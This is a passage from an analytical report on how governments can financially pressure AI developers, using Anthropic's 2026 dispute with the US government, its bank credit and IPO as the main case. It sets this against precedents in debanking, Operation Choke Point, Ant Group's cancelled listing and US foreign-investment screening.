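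Banks also offered to lend more. In 2025, seven banks gave Anthropic a five-year, $2.5 billion revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to an agreed limit, according to 李, in *IPO临近“弹药库”加码！Anthropic被曝拟将信贷额度扩大至超百亿美元*. By mid-August 2026, the company was expected to get more than the $10 billion it was seeking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In early September it was close to settling on $15 billion, according to 财联社's *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO* (2026), though people who described the talks said details could still change. The 17 banks named in the September report included all seven from the year before.

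The banks' willingness to lend is less informative because they had another reason to take part. Anthropic, which asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each, was about to sell shares to the public. A bank that commits more to a company's credit facility can expect a bigger role and bigger fees when the company lists, so a bank might have accepted some political risk on the loan to win that work. Still, a bank that seriously expected the government to destroy Anthropic or punish its lenders would have had little reason to want either the loan or the listing.

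Lenders to Anthropic's data centres could sometimes rely on more than the company's own promises. In July, banks were discussing a $15 billion loan to Nexus Data Centers, a developer planning a large site in Texas with Anthropic as its main tenant. According to 李, Google planned to guarantee billions of dollars of Anthropic's rent and electricity obligations, which would lower the banks' risk. Lenders might well have wanted a guarantee for such a young company even without its dispute with the US government. With the guarantee, though, the banks' willingness to lend would have depended on Google's credit as well as Anthropic's.

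Financing also continued after the appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September. A month later, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion transaction to support computing capacity for Anthropic (Bulusu, 2026, *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic’s compute usage*). This is better evidence about investors than the credit facility is, because the lenders knew that a court had upheld one of the designations.

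Anthropic then went public. On 10 November, it proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of these, so roughly $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion total went to the company, before fees. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

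Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They rose above $111 within minutes and then fell back, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows. The company was worth less than the $2 trillion that people had talked about in September. The court's ruling may have contributed to that, but the whole market had fallen and investors had become warier of borrowing for data centres, so the share price is weak evidence of the cost of the dispute.

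### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the court cases ended, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also warned that the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

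These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic was losing many customers in October. A company selling shares has good reason to list every serious risk, since shareholders may sue over one it left out. But the warnings do point to a kind of harm that sales figures would miss. A customer might spend as much as before but insist on the right to cancel if the government takes further action. Anthropic's revenue would not change, but the contract would be worth less, particularly to a lender counting on several years of payments.

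### Why growth does not measure the damage

The damage is the difference between what Anthropic sold and what it would have sold if the government had not blacklisted it, but only the actual sales figure is available.

Demand for Claude was already growing extremely fast. Anthropic's revenue increased twelvefold in 2025, according to Tangermann, and its annualised sales had doubled again by early March. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent higher than in the second quarter, according to Mowshowitz. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion and, since the first-half total was $16.3 billion, first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. Revenue in the second quarter, which followed the blacklisting, was therefore about two and a half times that of the first.

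Growth like this could easily hide a loss of several billion dollars. If the blacklisting cost Anthropic $3 billion in the first nine months of the year, the company would have earned about $36 billion without it, compared with the $33 billion it did earn, a difference of about 8 per cent. Nobody in March could have predicted the company's sales that precisely. Even the slower growth in the third quarter has explanations unrelated to the Pentagon. Mowshowitz attributed it to customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and a strong new model from OpenAI. He also mentioned claims that people use AI less in the summer.

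The most threatening measures were also in force for less than four weeks. After the court suspended Hegseth's boycott and the president's order, a bank or drug maker had much less reason to fear using Claude. The injunction still let the department lawfully stop buying from Anthropic, and it did not cover the section 4713 designation, which applied only to the department's purchases. The later sales figures therefore show how Anthropic did under a much weaker version of the blacklisting.

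Some government agencies also wanted Anthropic's next model. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around that time. A private company that saw this could reasonably conclude that using Claude would not get it into serious trouble. Anthropic may have recovered partly because it had released a model that officials were reluctant to do without, and a developer with an ordinary product could not count on that.

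A shortage of computing power could also have hidden some of the damage. Particle News reported that customers wanted more than Anthropic could easily supply, and that it was renting more capacity to keep up. If a frightened customer left, Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to customers who were waiting, and total revenue would barely change. The loss to Anthropic in 2026 really would have been small in that case, but the same boycott would do more damage to a developer with spare capacity, because no customers would be waiting to replace those that left.

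The dispute could also have brought in customers who admired Anthropic's position or heard of Claude because of it. Revenue figures combine any such gains with the losses. A government considering blacklisting another company would want to know the losses separately, since that company might not get the same publicity.

Anthropic could make a better estimate by comparing how spending changed after 27 February among customers that earn a lot from the government and those that earn nothing from it. If spending by both groups had been growing by 20 per cent a month, for example, and growth fell to 10 per cent only among government contractors, the ten-point difference would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect on them. But the financial and pharmaceutical companies that drew back in March may have had little or no government business. If so, the blacklisting also reduced spending in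 the comparison group, and this method would understate the harm.

The blacklisting probably cost Anthropic at least tens of millions of dollars, and possibly several billion. It did not cause the collapse in funding that Rao feared, but it might have if every measure had stayed in force. Executives at another AI developer would have to consider that possibility if they received the same threat.

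### Whether Anthropic changed its terms

Anthropic kept both exceptions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In its 26 February statement, it said it would prefer to keep serving the department "with our two requested safeguards in place". The August ruling found that Anthropic's terms for military users had included both exceptions throughout. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge to the remaining designation, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

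In early March, Amodei apologised for the tone of the leaked memo about OpenAI and the department, which he said did not reflect "careful or considered views". The Times of India called this a complete U-turn, but the apology did not cover the contract terms, and Anthropic sued on the next working day.

Investors who bought shares in November cannot easily make Anthropic settle, even if they come to think the dispute is costing them money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally choose most of the board.

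## Can a government cut a company off from its bank?

In September 2026, 17 banks were close to finalizing a large credit facility with Anthropic while the company was still fighting the US government in court. Banks have been much less willing to serve gun dealers, payday lenders and cryptocurrency companies, sometimes because of government officials. Losing its bank can hurt a company more than losing a big customer, because without an account it cannot easily pay staff, collect money or borrow.

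Debanking means a bank closes or refuses a customer's account or credit for reasons other than the customer's own financial risk. Officials can cause this without ordering it, because they supervise the bank. They can also use a law that requires banks to freeze the customer's money.

### How a hint can close an account

Governments inspect banks far more closely than most other companies. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which include most of the largest ones. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks chartered by the states. Examiners from these agencies can read a bank's files, see who its customers are and question its managers.

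The examiners then grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A bank with a poor grade pays more for deposit insurance and may not get permission to buy another bank. Examiners can also criticise it in writing or require it to hold more capital. The law generally forbids the bank to reveal its grades or what the examiners told it.

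Suppose an examiner remarks that gun dealers seem like risky customers. The bank earns perhaps $5,000 a year from a local dealer's account, and it hopes to get approval for a merger next spring. Its managers may well decide that the account is not worth an argument. They close it, though the examiner may not have meant them to, and tell the dealer it was a business decision. The dealer has no order to challenge in court and may never learn of the remark.

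Supervisors made such remarks easier to justify by examining banks for reputation risk, the risk to a bank from bad publicity about its customers. The OCC made it one of nine official categories of risk in 1995. An examiner who criticises a loan as too risky can point to the borrower's debts and income, but one who cites reputation risk has to guess how the public will react to a customer, and may simply be expressing a personal dislike. In a joint notice with the OCC, the FDIC (2026) acknowledged that supervision for reputation risk had at times reflected "individual perspectives of agency staff rather than data-driven conclusions".

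Some commenters on that notice defended the old approach. They argued that a damaged reputation can drive away a bank's depositors, as in the failures of spring 2023, and that examining banks for this risk helps catch fraud early. The agencies replied that depositors fled in 2023 because they doubted the banks' finances, which examiners can still investigate. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for the ordinary grades. This finding is a good reason to doubt the ratings' value, although the agencies were defending a change the president had asked for.

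### When the law requires a freeze

A legal freeze is stronger than a hint from officials because a bank cannot ignore it, but to impose one, officials have to use a specific power and leave a record.

| Tool | What officials need | Which banks it reaches | What the customer can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory pressure | Nothing in writing | Banks that hear the message and fear the supervisor | Often nothing, because there is no order |
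| Sanctions | A finding under a sanctions law, usually with a foreign link | Every bank in that country's jurisdiction | The listing |
| Emergency order | A declared emergency | Every institution the order covers | The declaration and the order |
| Court-ordered freeze | Evidence that satisfies a judge | Banks holding the money | The court's order |

Sanctions are a particularly strong way for the US government to cut a company off from its bank. The Treasury keeps a list of people and companies whose property banks must block, and it can fine a bank that lets a payment through by mistake. Foreign banks often comply too, because they need access to dollars. The main statute behind these powers requires a foreign interest in the property, so officials could use them more easily against a Chinese AI developer than against an American one. But the Treasury can still sanction American organizations,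 as it did in 2001 when it froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, over its alleged support for Hamas.

Canada used emergency powers to freeze bank accounts in February 2022, after protesters, many of them truckers, blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February and then ordered financial institutions to stop dealing with people involved in the banned protests. Police passed names to the banks, which froze roughly 280 accounts holding about C$8 million. The banks did not need a court order, and the measures protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The government gave up the emergency powers on 23 February.

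Judges took much longer to rule on whether this was lawful. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, and an appeal court later upheld its ruling. The courts also found that the measures infringed freedom of expression and the right to be secure against unreasonable search and seizure, according to a civil liberties group's statement (Canada Free Press, *Justice Centre disappointed Supreme Court will hear Emergencies Act appeal*). The government accuses the judges of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

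More than four years after the freezes, their legality is still unsettled. A protester could wait for the answer, but a company with thousands of employees to pay would need a judge to intervene within days.

### Operation Choke Point

The best evidence about informal pressure comes from Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice ran with help from the FDIC. Its official purpose was to stop fraudulent merchants by targeting the banks and payment processors that handled their money. Department lawyers proposed it in November 2012. In one memo, quoted in *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024), they observed that banks were "sensitive to the risk of civil and/or criminal liability and regulatory actions".

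The department issued 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors between February and August 2013. It drew on a list of "high-risk" merchants that the FDIC had published in 2011 as informal guidance. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as tobacco shops, ammunition dealers and dating services. Banks started dropping customers in these industries early in 2013.

The FDIC's inspector general later found no evidence that the agency had used the list to choose which banks to target. But some bank executives told the inspector general that the list had given them the impression that the FDIC disapproved of these merchants. Some of the pressure was more explicit. An economist who was an expert witness in the payday lenders' lawsuit found agreements between banks and FDIC regional offices that prohibited the banks from processing payments for firearms merchants.

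When the department shut the operation down in August 2017, it acknowledged that the subpoenas had led investigators to other criminal activity. The Intercept (2017) argued that the operation had worked, and reported that one case, against the payday lender Scott Tucker, produced a $1.27 billion payout. These results are a reasonable defence of investigating banks that process payments for fraudsters, but they do not justify discouraging banks from serving a whole industry in which most businesses may be obeying the law.

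### Did it choke the companies?

Sachdeva, Silva, Slutzky and Xu tested whether the pressure deprived companies of credit. They used confidential Federal Reserve records of business loans above $1 million from banks with at least $50 billion in assets, covering mid-2012 to mid-2016. Their sample contained 5,670 companies in the targeted industries, 595 of them listed on a stock exchange. They excluded industries that might be illegal, as well as financial firms, including payday lenders, one of the operation's main targets.

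A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a bank might have cut its lending to gun dealers anyway. The authors therefore compared banks that the department had targeted with banks that it had not targeted, or not yet. They looked at loans to companies of similar size in the same industry, state and quarter. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(credit) = β × targeted + bank + firm + group × quarter + other bank characteristics + error

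"Targeted" changes from 0 to 1 when the department targets the bank. The bank and firm terms remove lasting differences between banks and between companies, and the "group × quarter" term removes changes that affect all similar companies at the same time. β then measures the change in lending associated with the targeting. The method works only if lending by targeted and untargeted banks would have followed similar paths without the targeting. That is plausible, since their lending showed no difference in trend beforehand and the banks were similar in size, capital and profitability.

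| Outcome | Change after a bank became a target |
|---|---|
| Credit from targeted banks, all affected companies | Down 4.6% |
| Credit from targeted banks, companies with assets below $250 million | Down 9.5% |
| Credit from targeted banks, larger companies | No significant change |
| Chance of losing a lending relationship with a targeted bank | Up 4.5 percentage points a quarter |
| Chance of losing one with another bank | Down 4.2 percentage points a quarter |
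| Chance of starting a relationship with any new bank | Up 3.4 percentage points a quarter |
| Total credit from all banks in the data | No significant change |
| Debt, profitability and investment | No significant change |

The pressure clearly changed what the targeted banks did. In an ordinary quarter, just under 5 per cent of companies lost a lending relationship with any bank, so an increase of 4.5 points is large. Targeted banks also shortened the loans they made to smaller companies by about two months and asked for collateral more often, but they did not charge higher interest rates.

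But most companies replaced the lost credit with loans from other banks. They kept the lenders that were not under pressure, found new ones, and invested and earned about as much as before. Large, profitable companies even increased their total credit, perhaps as insurance against losing another bank. Total credit fell modestly only for smaller companies that already had a lot of debt. Xu compared the operation to turning off one tap in a row of running taps, in the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, which also reports that the Journal of Financial Economics published the study.

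The study checked several other explanations. Among banks lending to the same company in the same quarter, the targeted ones still cut lending more. When the targeting dates were assigned at random 1,000 times, the average effect disappeared. Companies in the targeted industries did not drop out of the data unusually often, as they would have if the operation had put many of them out of business.

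The department's list of targeted banks is redacted, so the paper reconstructs it mainly from the expert testimony in the payday lenders' lawsuit, checked against other documents. If the reconstruction puts some banks in the wrong group, the paper probably underestimates how much the targeted banks cut lending.

The study also provides little evidence about the smallest businesses, because its loan data leaves out those that have never borrowed $1 million. A shop that needs a current account and a way to take card payments could lose weeks of sales if its bank suddenly closed its account, even if it eventually found another bank. The study therefore does not show that Choke Point hurt nobody.

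The study also did not test what happens when nearly all banks withdraw. It stresses that the operation was not a blanket ban and that credit was easy to find at the time. It also cites research by Daniel Green and Boris Vallee, who found that coal companies could not fully replace the loans they lost when banks left the sector. Informal pressure may therefore succeed only when it reaches enough banks.

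### The crypto letters

The FDIC pressured banks more directly over cryptocurrency. Between March 2022 and May 2023, it wrote to about two dozen banks asking them to pause or not expand their crypto-related activities while it gathered more information. The letters became public after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, helped bring a lawsuit to obtain them.

In its letters, the FDIC asked only for a pause, but a pause with no end date can last indefinitely. The agency's inspector general criticised it in 2023 for giving banks no timetable for its review and no clear account of how the review would end. Travis Hill, who became acting chairman in 2025, said the agency had almost always resisted banks' crypto proposals.

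Crypto companies and their supporters in Congress called this "Operation Choke Point 2.0". The comparison is fair in one respect, since the FDIC discouraged a lawful activity without making a rule against it. But many of the letters were about services that banks themselves wanted to offer, such as letting customers buy bitcoin, rather than about crypto companies' accounts. Those letters are better evidence that supervisors can stop a bank's new product than that supervisors told banks to close particular accounts. The FDIC also had good reason to be cautious, because crypto prices collapsed in 2022 and the exchange FTX failed that November.

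### The new US rules

President Trump's August 2025 executive order on "fair banking" required regulators to stop considering reputation risk in their supervision. It also required them to identify financial institutions whose past or present policies encouraged debanking over customers' politics, religion or lawful business, and to take remedial action, as Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* explains.

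The OCC (2025) examined the nine largest national banks and, in its preliminary findings, described restrictions on industries including Arctic oil drilling, coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco, adult entertainment and crypto. One bank had limited its dealings with certain industries because their activities, though lawful, were "contrary to [the bank's] values". Others gave extra scrutiny to customers who attracted bad publicity.

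The OCC published its full report on 14 October 2026, after receiving about 420,000 pages of documents and reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints. It concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to customers losing access to services (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, went further and called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had debanked customers.

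The documents are strong evidence of the policies, some of which the banks had published themselves. They show less clearly how many customers the banks turned away, because the OCC also counted a policy as a restriction if it required a senior manager to approve the customer. The preliminary findings also did not examine whether the OCC's own examiners had encouraged the banks' choices.

Four months before the full report came out, the OCC and the FDIC had also restricted their own staff through a final rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026. The rule forbids them to criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, or to encourage it to drop a customer because of the customer's political views or constitutionally protected speech. They also may not encourage a bank to drop a customer solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically disfavoured business that the regulators think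 could embarrass the bank. The rule covers spoken remarks and informal comments, as well as lower grades, refused licences and higher capital requirements. It would therefore cover the examiner who disparaged gun dealers.

Supervisors keep several powers that can still lead to closed accounts:

- They can criticise a bank over credit, market or operational risk, including the risk of lending too much to one industry.
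- They can enforce sanctions and the laws against money laundering.
- They can take other action that happens to hurt a lawful industry, provided that they did not intend to punish it.

The agencies recognised that an examiner could use one of these concerns as a pretext, and they prohibited that too. They listed poorly supported claims, different treatment of similar companies, and measures that cut a business off from banking altogether as signs of a hidden motive. But the rule sets no penalty for an examiner who breaks it and gives customers no procedure for challenging a breach. Supervision also remains confidential, so a customer may never learn of a breach.

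The rule applies only to the two agencies that made it. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in February 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks*, 2026). The rule does not cover the Department of Justice, which ran Choke Point, or state officials, including financial regulators like the one in New York whose dealings with insurers led to the Supreme Court case NRA v. Vullo.

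### Pressure to keep customers

The rule still lets banks turn customers away. The agencies rejected requests to make banks serve everyone or explain why they had closed an account. But the OCC now considers a bank's record of debanking when the bank applies for certain licences, and when it grades the bank's service to its local community. It has promised to refer unlawful cases to the attorney general, and Gould has said further changes to supervision may follow. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small companies, also ordered its lenders to stop debanking and report back, according to *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities* (2025) from ICBA, a trade association for small banks.

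A bank that wants its next licence now has reason to keep a customer it would otherwise drop, whereas the earlier pressure was to drop customers. The legal commentator Walter Olson objects to both kinds of pressure. He criticised Choke Point because he thought the government should not choose which lawful customers banks turn away, and he also argued that banks should be free to follow their conscience.

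Supporters of the new policy can answer that banks differ from ordinary businesses because they need a government licence, the government insures their deposits, and a customer whom every bank refuses can hardly do business. This is a good argument for guaranteeing everyone a basic account, but a weaker one for making a bank finance an Arctic oil well, since an oil company can borrow elsewhere and the bank's shareholders bear much of the loss if the loan isn't repaid. In its findings, the OCC calls both refusing an account and refusing financing debanking.

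### Could it work on a frontier developer?

Bank supervisors and banks keep their conversations secret, so it is hard to know whether any government has asked banks to drop a frontier AI developer. The documented pressure on Anthropic in 2026 went through federal agencies, defence contractors and the companies in one investor's portfolio, not through bank supervisors. If officials quietly discouraged banks from lending to Anthropic, they had little success.

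A small company is much easier to cut off than a large one. If its only bank, which also provides its only credit line, closes its account, the company has to find a new bank before the next payday, and that bank may wonder why the old one left. A large developer already deals with many banks and can move its business among them. If each bank independently had a 50 per cent chance of giving in to pressure, a company with 17 banks would have about a 1 in 131,000 chance of losing them all, compared with 1 in 2 for a company with one bank.

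The banks would also have more to lose. At a hypothetical fee of 1 per cent, they would have shared more than $800 million from Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale. A bank that would drop a gun dealer to avoid an awkward conversation might hire lawyers to keep Anthropic as a customer.

However, banks do not make these decisions independently if the same officials are pressing all of them. The OCC supervises JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo, and could contact all four on the same day. Operation Choke Point left most companies with plenty of other lenders, but a campaign against one developer could focus on the few dozen banks large enough to serve it.

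Small banks could not fill the gap, because US law generally limits a national bank's loans to one borrower to 15 per cent of its capital, unless the borrower provides certain kinds of collateral. A bank would therefore need more than $8 billion in capital to lend Anthropic the $1.25 billion it requested from its most active banks. A local bank with $100 million in capital could lend $15 million, so replacing a $15 billion facility would take a thousand such banks. Foreign banks and private investment funds could provide some of the money, but many foreign banks have US branches to protect.

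How much this would hurt depends on which services the developer lost. With $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, Anthropic could manage without its credit facility for some time, but it could not operate for long without any bank to hold its money and pay its staff. Officials would, however, find it harder to take away basic accounts than credit, because a bank takes little financial risk in holding a rich customer's deposits and would struggle to give an innocent reason for closing the account.

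The new US rules give a developer some protection. In March 2026, a bank with a policy of reviewing controversial customers might have reviewed Anthropic without any official asking it to. Such a bank now has to consider how the OCC would view that policy. An examiner who told a bank to avoid a developer because of the developer's public statements on AI safety would probably break the June rule. But the rule would not stop an official in the White House or the Department of War from phoning a bank with the same request.

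Officials could also give a reason that the rule allows. An examiner could tell a bank that it has lent too much to one developer and its suppliers, and might well be right, given the size of frontier developers' computing commitments. The bank could not tell the developer what the examiner had said, and the developer could not easily find out whether the examiner was really worried about its debts.

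## Can a government make it harder for a developer to raise money?

Frontier developers have raised most of their money by selling shares, not by borrowing from banks. Officials have less day-to-day influence over investors than over banks, because no agency inspects a venture capital fund as closely as the OCC inspects JPMorgan Chase. But governments often control something that a share sale needs, such as permission to list on a stock exchange or accept foreign investment. They can also frighten investors into asking for a lower share price.

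| Tool | Who decides | How long it takes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market listing | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Usually a few months | Revise the prospectus or raise money privately |
| Chinese stock-market listing | The exchange and the securities regulator | Months, and a suspension has no set end | Restructure and apply again |
| US screening of foreign investors | A committee led by the Treasury, or the president for a ban | Up to about four months, or longer if the parties refile | Limit the investor's rights or find another investor |
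| Chinese screening of foreign investors | An office in the state planning agency | Up to about 105 working days, with extensions | Accept conditions or undo the deal |
| US limits on investing in China | The Treasury writes the rule and each investor applies it | No approval stage | Find investors from elsewhere or move abroad |
| US trade blacklist | A committee of four or five departments | Immediate, with no end date | Ask for removal or buy from other countries |
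| Public hostility | Any senior official | Immediate | Pay more or live off its cash |

US listing rules give officials fairly little room to punish a company. SEC staff check whether a prospectus tells investors what they need to know, not whether the company is a good investment. If the staff stalled, the company could in principle let its registration take effect automatically 20 days after filing. But the SEC could issue a stop order, and few banks would want to sell shares over its objections. Anthropic listed in November 2026 while still fighting one of the government's designations in court, so the SEC evidently did not hold up its listing for long.

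### What fear does to the price

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a value of roughly $380 billion, according to Estrada (2026), in *Can Anthropic’s CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm Washington calls a ‘risk’?* That value includes the new money, so investors thought the company was worth $350 billion before the round. If V is the value before a round and I is the amount raised, the new investors receive

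share of the company = I / (V + I).

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money, so it sold 7.9 per cent of itself (30/380). If government pressure had cut its value before the round by a tenth, from $350 billion to $315 billion, it would have had to sell 8.7 per cent (30/345) to raise the same sum.

| Fall in value before the round | Value before the round | Share sold to raise $30 billion |
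|---|---|---|
| None | $350 billion | 7.9% |
| 10% | $315 billion | 8.7% |
| 50% | $175 billion | 14.6% |
| 90% | $35 billion | 46.2% |

The company still raises $30 billion in every row, but the pressure leaves its founders, employees and earlier investors owning less of it. Similarly, the company can still borrow, but at a higher interest rate. One extra percentage point of interest on $15 billion costs $150 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

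These figures also indicate how much risk investors would have to perceive. If nothing else changed, an investor who saw a 10 per cent chance that officials would destroy the company would value it about 10 per cent lower. An extra percentage point of interest compensates a lender for roughly a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the whole loan. Capital therefore becomes more expensive long before it becomes unavailable, and a developer that can pay the higher price can keep training models.

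But the arithmetic holds only if someone will always buy at a low enough price. A pension fund may refuse to hold shares in a company that the government calls a security risk, however cheap they are. In the case shown in the table's last row, existing shareholders might also prefer cutting spending to selling nearly half the company.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Estrada in March that the designation was "a nightmare situation for Anthropic". But less than three months later, investors valued the company at more than twice the February figure, so fear alone had not stopped it from raising money. To stop a developer from raising money, a government generally needs the power to block a transaction.

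### Ant Group's cancelled listing

China used that power in November 2020 against Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and a large consumer lending business. Ant was about to sell $35 billion of shares (Fortune, 2020) in what would have been the world's largest initial public offering. Investors expected Ant to be worth roughly $310 billion when trading began in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November (McGregor, *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*, 2020). Small investors had ordered $2.8 trillion of shares (Axios, *How we got here*, 2020).

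In late October Jack Ma, Ant's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange cited the meeting and a change in financial technology regulation, and concluded that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing".

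Regulators had summoned Ant's leaders, and the exchange treated the summons as a reason to doubt that Ant could list. It did not accuse Ant of breaking any rule. Ant also halted the Hong Kong half of the sale, and on 5 November it and its underwriters announced that they had suspended the Shanghai offering. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) described this as the company's own decision, although by then Ant had little choice.

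Regulators were seriously concerned that Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but supplied only about 2 per cent of the money, leaving banks with most of the risk. Draft rules published on the day of the meeting would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of such joint loans. Anyone who bought shares that week would have paid a price based on profits that the rules were likely to reduce. But regulators had known about the loans when they cleared the offering in October. Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic & International Studies told Axios that such a late and dramatic halt "had to be a political decision", and the timing supports that view.

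Ant was profitable and survived without the $35 billion. Over the next two years it reorganised under financial regulators' supervision, and Ma gave up voting control. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion. Zhang, in a South China Morning Post timeline, took the fine as a sign that a 32-month crackdown on technology companies had ended. That month Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the valuation investors had expected in 2020.

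A frontier developer that lost a listing of that size would be in a worse position than Ant if it was losing money and had already promised to pay for data centres. It might give in sooner, or have to accept whatever terms private investors offered.

### What the crackdown cost other companies

By July 2023, Alibaba, Tencent and other large Chinese technology companies had lost roughly $1.1 trillion in market value on the Hong Kong exchange since Ant Group's stock listing was halted, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. China's economy also slowed and interest rates rose abroad during that period, so officials caused only part of the loss.

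Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* compares share prices with the wider market around the dates of particular government actions. Alibaba fell by about 15 per cent relative to the market when the competition regulator opened an investigation on 24 December 2020. Over seven days, the drop was 8.5 per cent. Alibaba was then worth more than $600 billion, so even the smaller drop meant a loss of over $50 billion. The eventual fine was $2.79 billion, so investors were evidently worried about much more than the fine.

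The investigated companies' share prices rose when the Chinese investigations ended, presumably because investors then knew the penalty. The opening of European and American competition cases had almost no effect on the value of US technology companies. Zhao suggests this is because those cases take longer and their results are less certain. If so, investors in an American developer might react less to the announcement of an investigation than Alibaba's investors did, at least while they expect courts to restrain the government.

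The crackdown also affected companies too young to be publicly traded. Rong, Sokol and colleagues studied venture funding after China introduced competition guidelines for online platforms in February 2021, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. They compared 41 industries where companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were heavily involved to 127 where they were not. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of investments per month fell by 22.66 per cent in the affected industries relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 per cent. Most of the decline was in funding for very young companies.

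The guidelines were formal regulation, which makes this imperfect evidence about informal pressure. The Ant halt came three months earlier, and regulators took many other actions against the same companies during the period, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one action. Some of the fall may also reflect caution by the large platforms, which had been major investors in start-ups, rather than the fears of independent funds. The result is still useful because the start-ups were not the targets. Officials who move against one large AI developer could similarly make it harder for smaller companies to raise money, including some they want to help.

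Delays in raising money can harm a company even when the money eventually arrives. China stopped all new listings on its main exchanges from September 2008 to July 2009 and again from October 2012 to January 2014. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Interventions in Initial Public Offerings and Firm Innovation in China* describes how Lin William Cong and Sabrina Howell compared companies that listed just before these suspensions with approved companies whose listings were delayed by them. The first group waited an average of three months between approval and listing, and the second waited 16 months.

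A year after approval, the delayed companies were applying for 28 per cent fewer patents. In the fourth year, long after they had listed, they were still applying for 18 per cent fewer. The comparison is fairly convincing because the suspensions covered every company, so officials were not singling out weak or troublesome ones.

A shortage of cash does not seem to explain most of the damage. State-owned companies, which could borrow easily, suffered as much as private ones. Cong and Howell concluded that uncertainty had made managers less willing to take risks, and found that companies recovered better if they replaced their chief executive. Patents are a poor measure of progress at an AI developer, which may keep its best ideas secret. But a developer deciding whether to order chips two years ahead would face the same uncertainty about when its money would come.

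### Screening foreign money in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is made up of several government departments and led by the Treasury. It can review deals that give a foreign investor control of an American company, as well as some smaller foreign investments in companies that handle sensitive technology or personal data. It can set conditions for clearing a deal, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

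The best-known AI cases involve chip companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed. Cerebras, which makes large AI chips, filed to go public in September 2024, but a CFIUS review of an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, delayed the listing. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025. Cerebras withdrew the filing that October, just after raising $1.1 billion privately.

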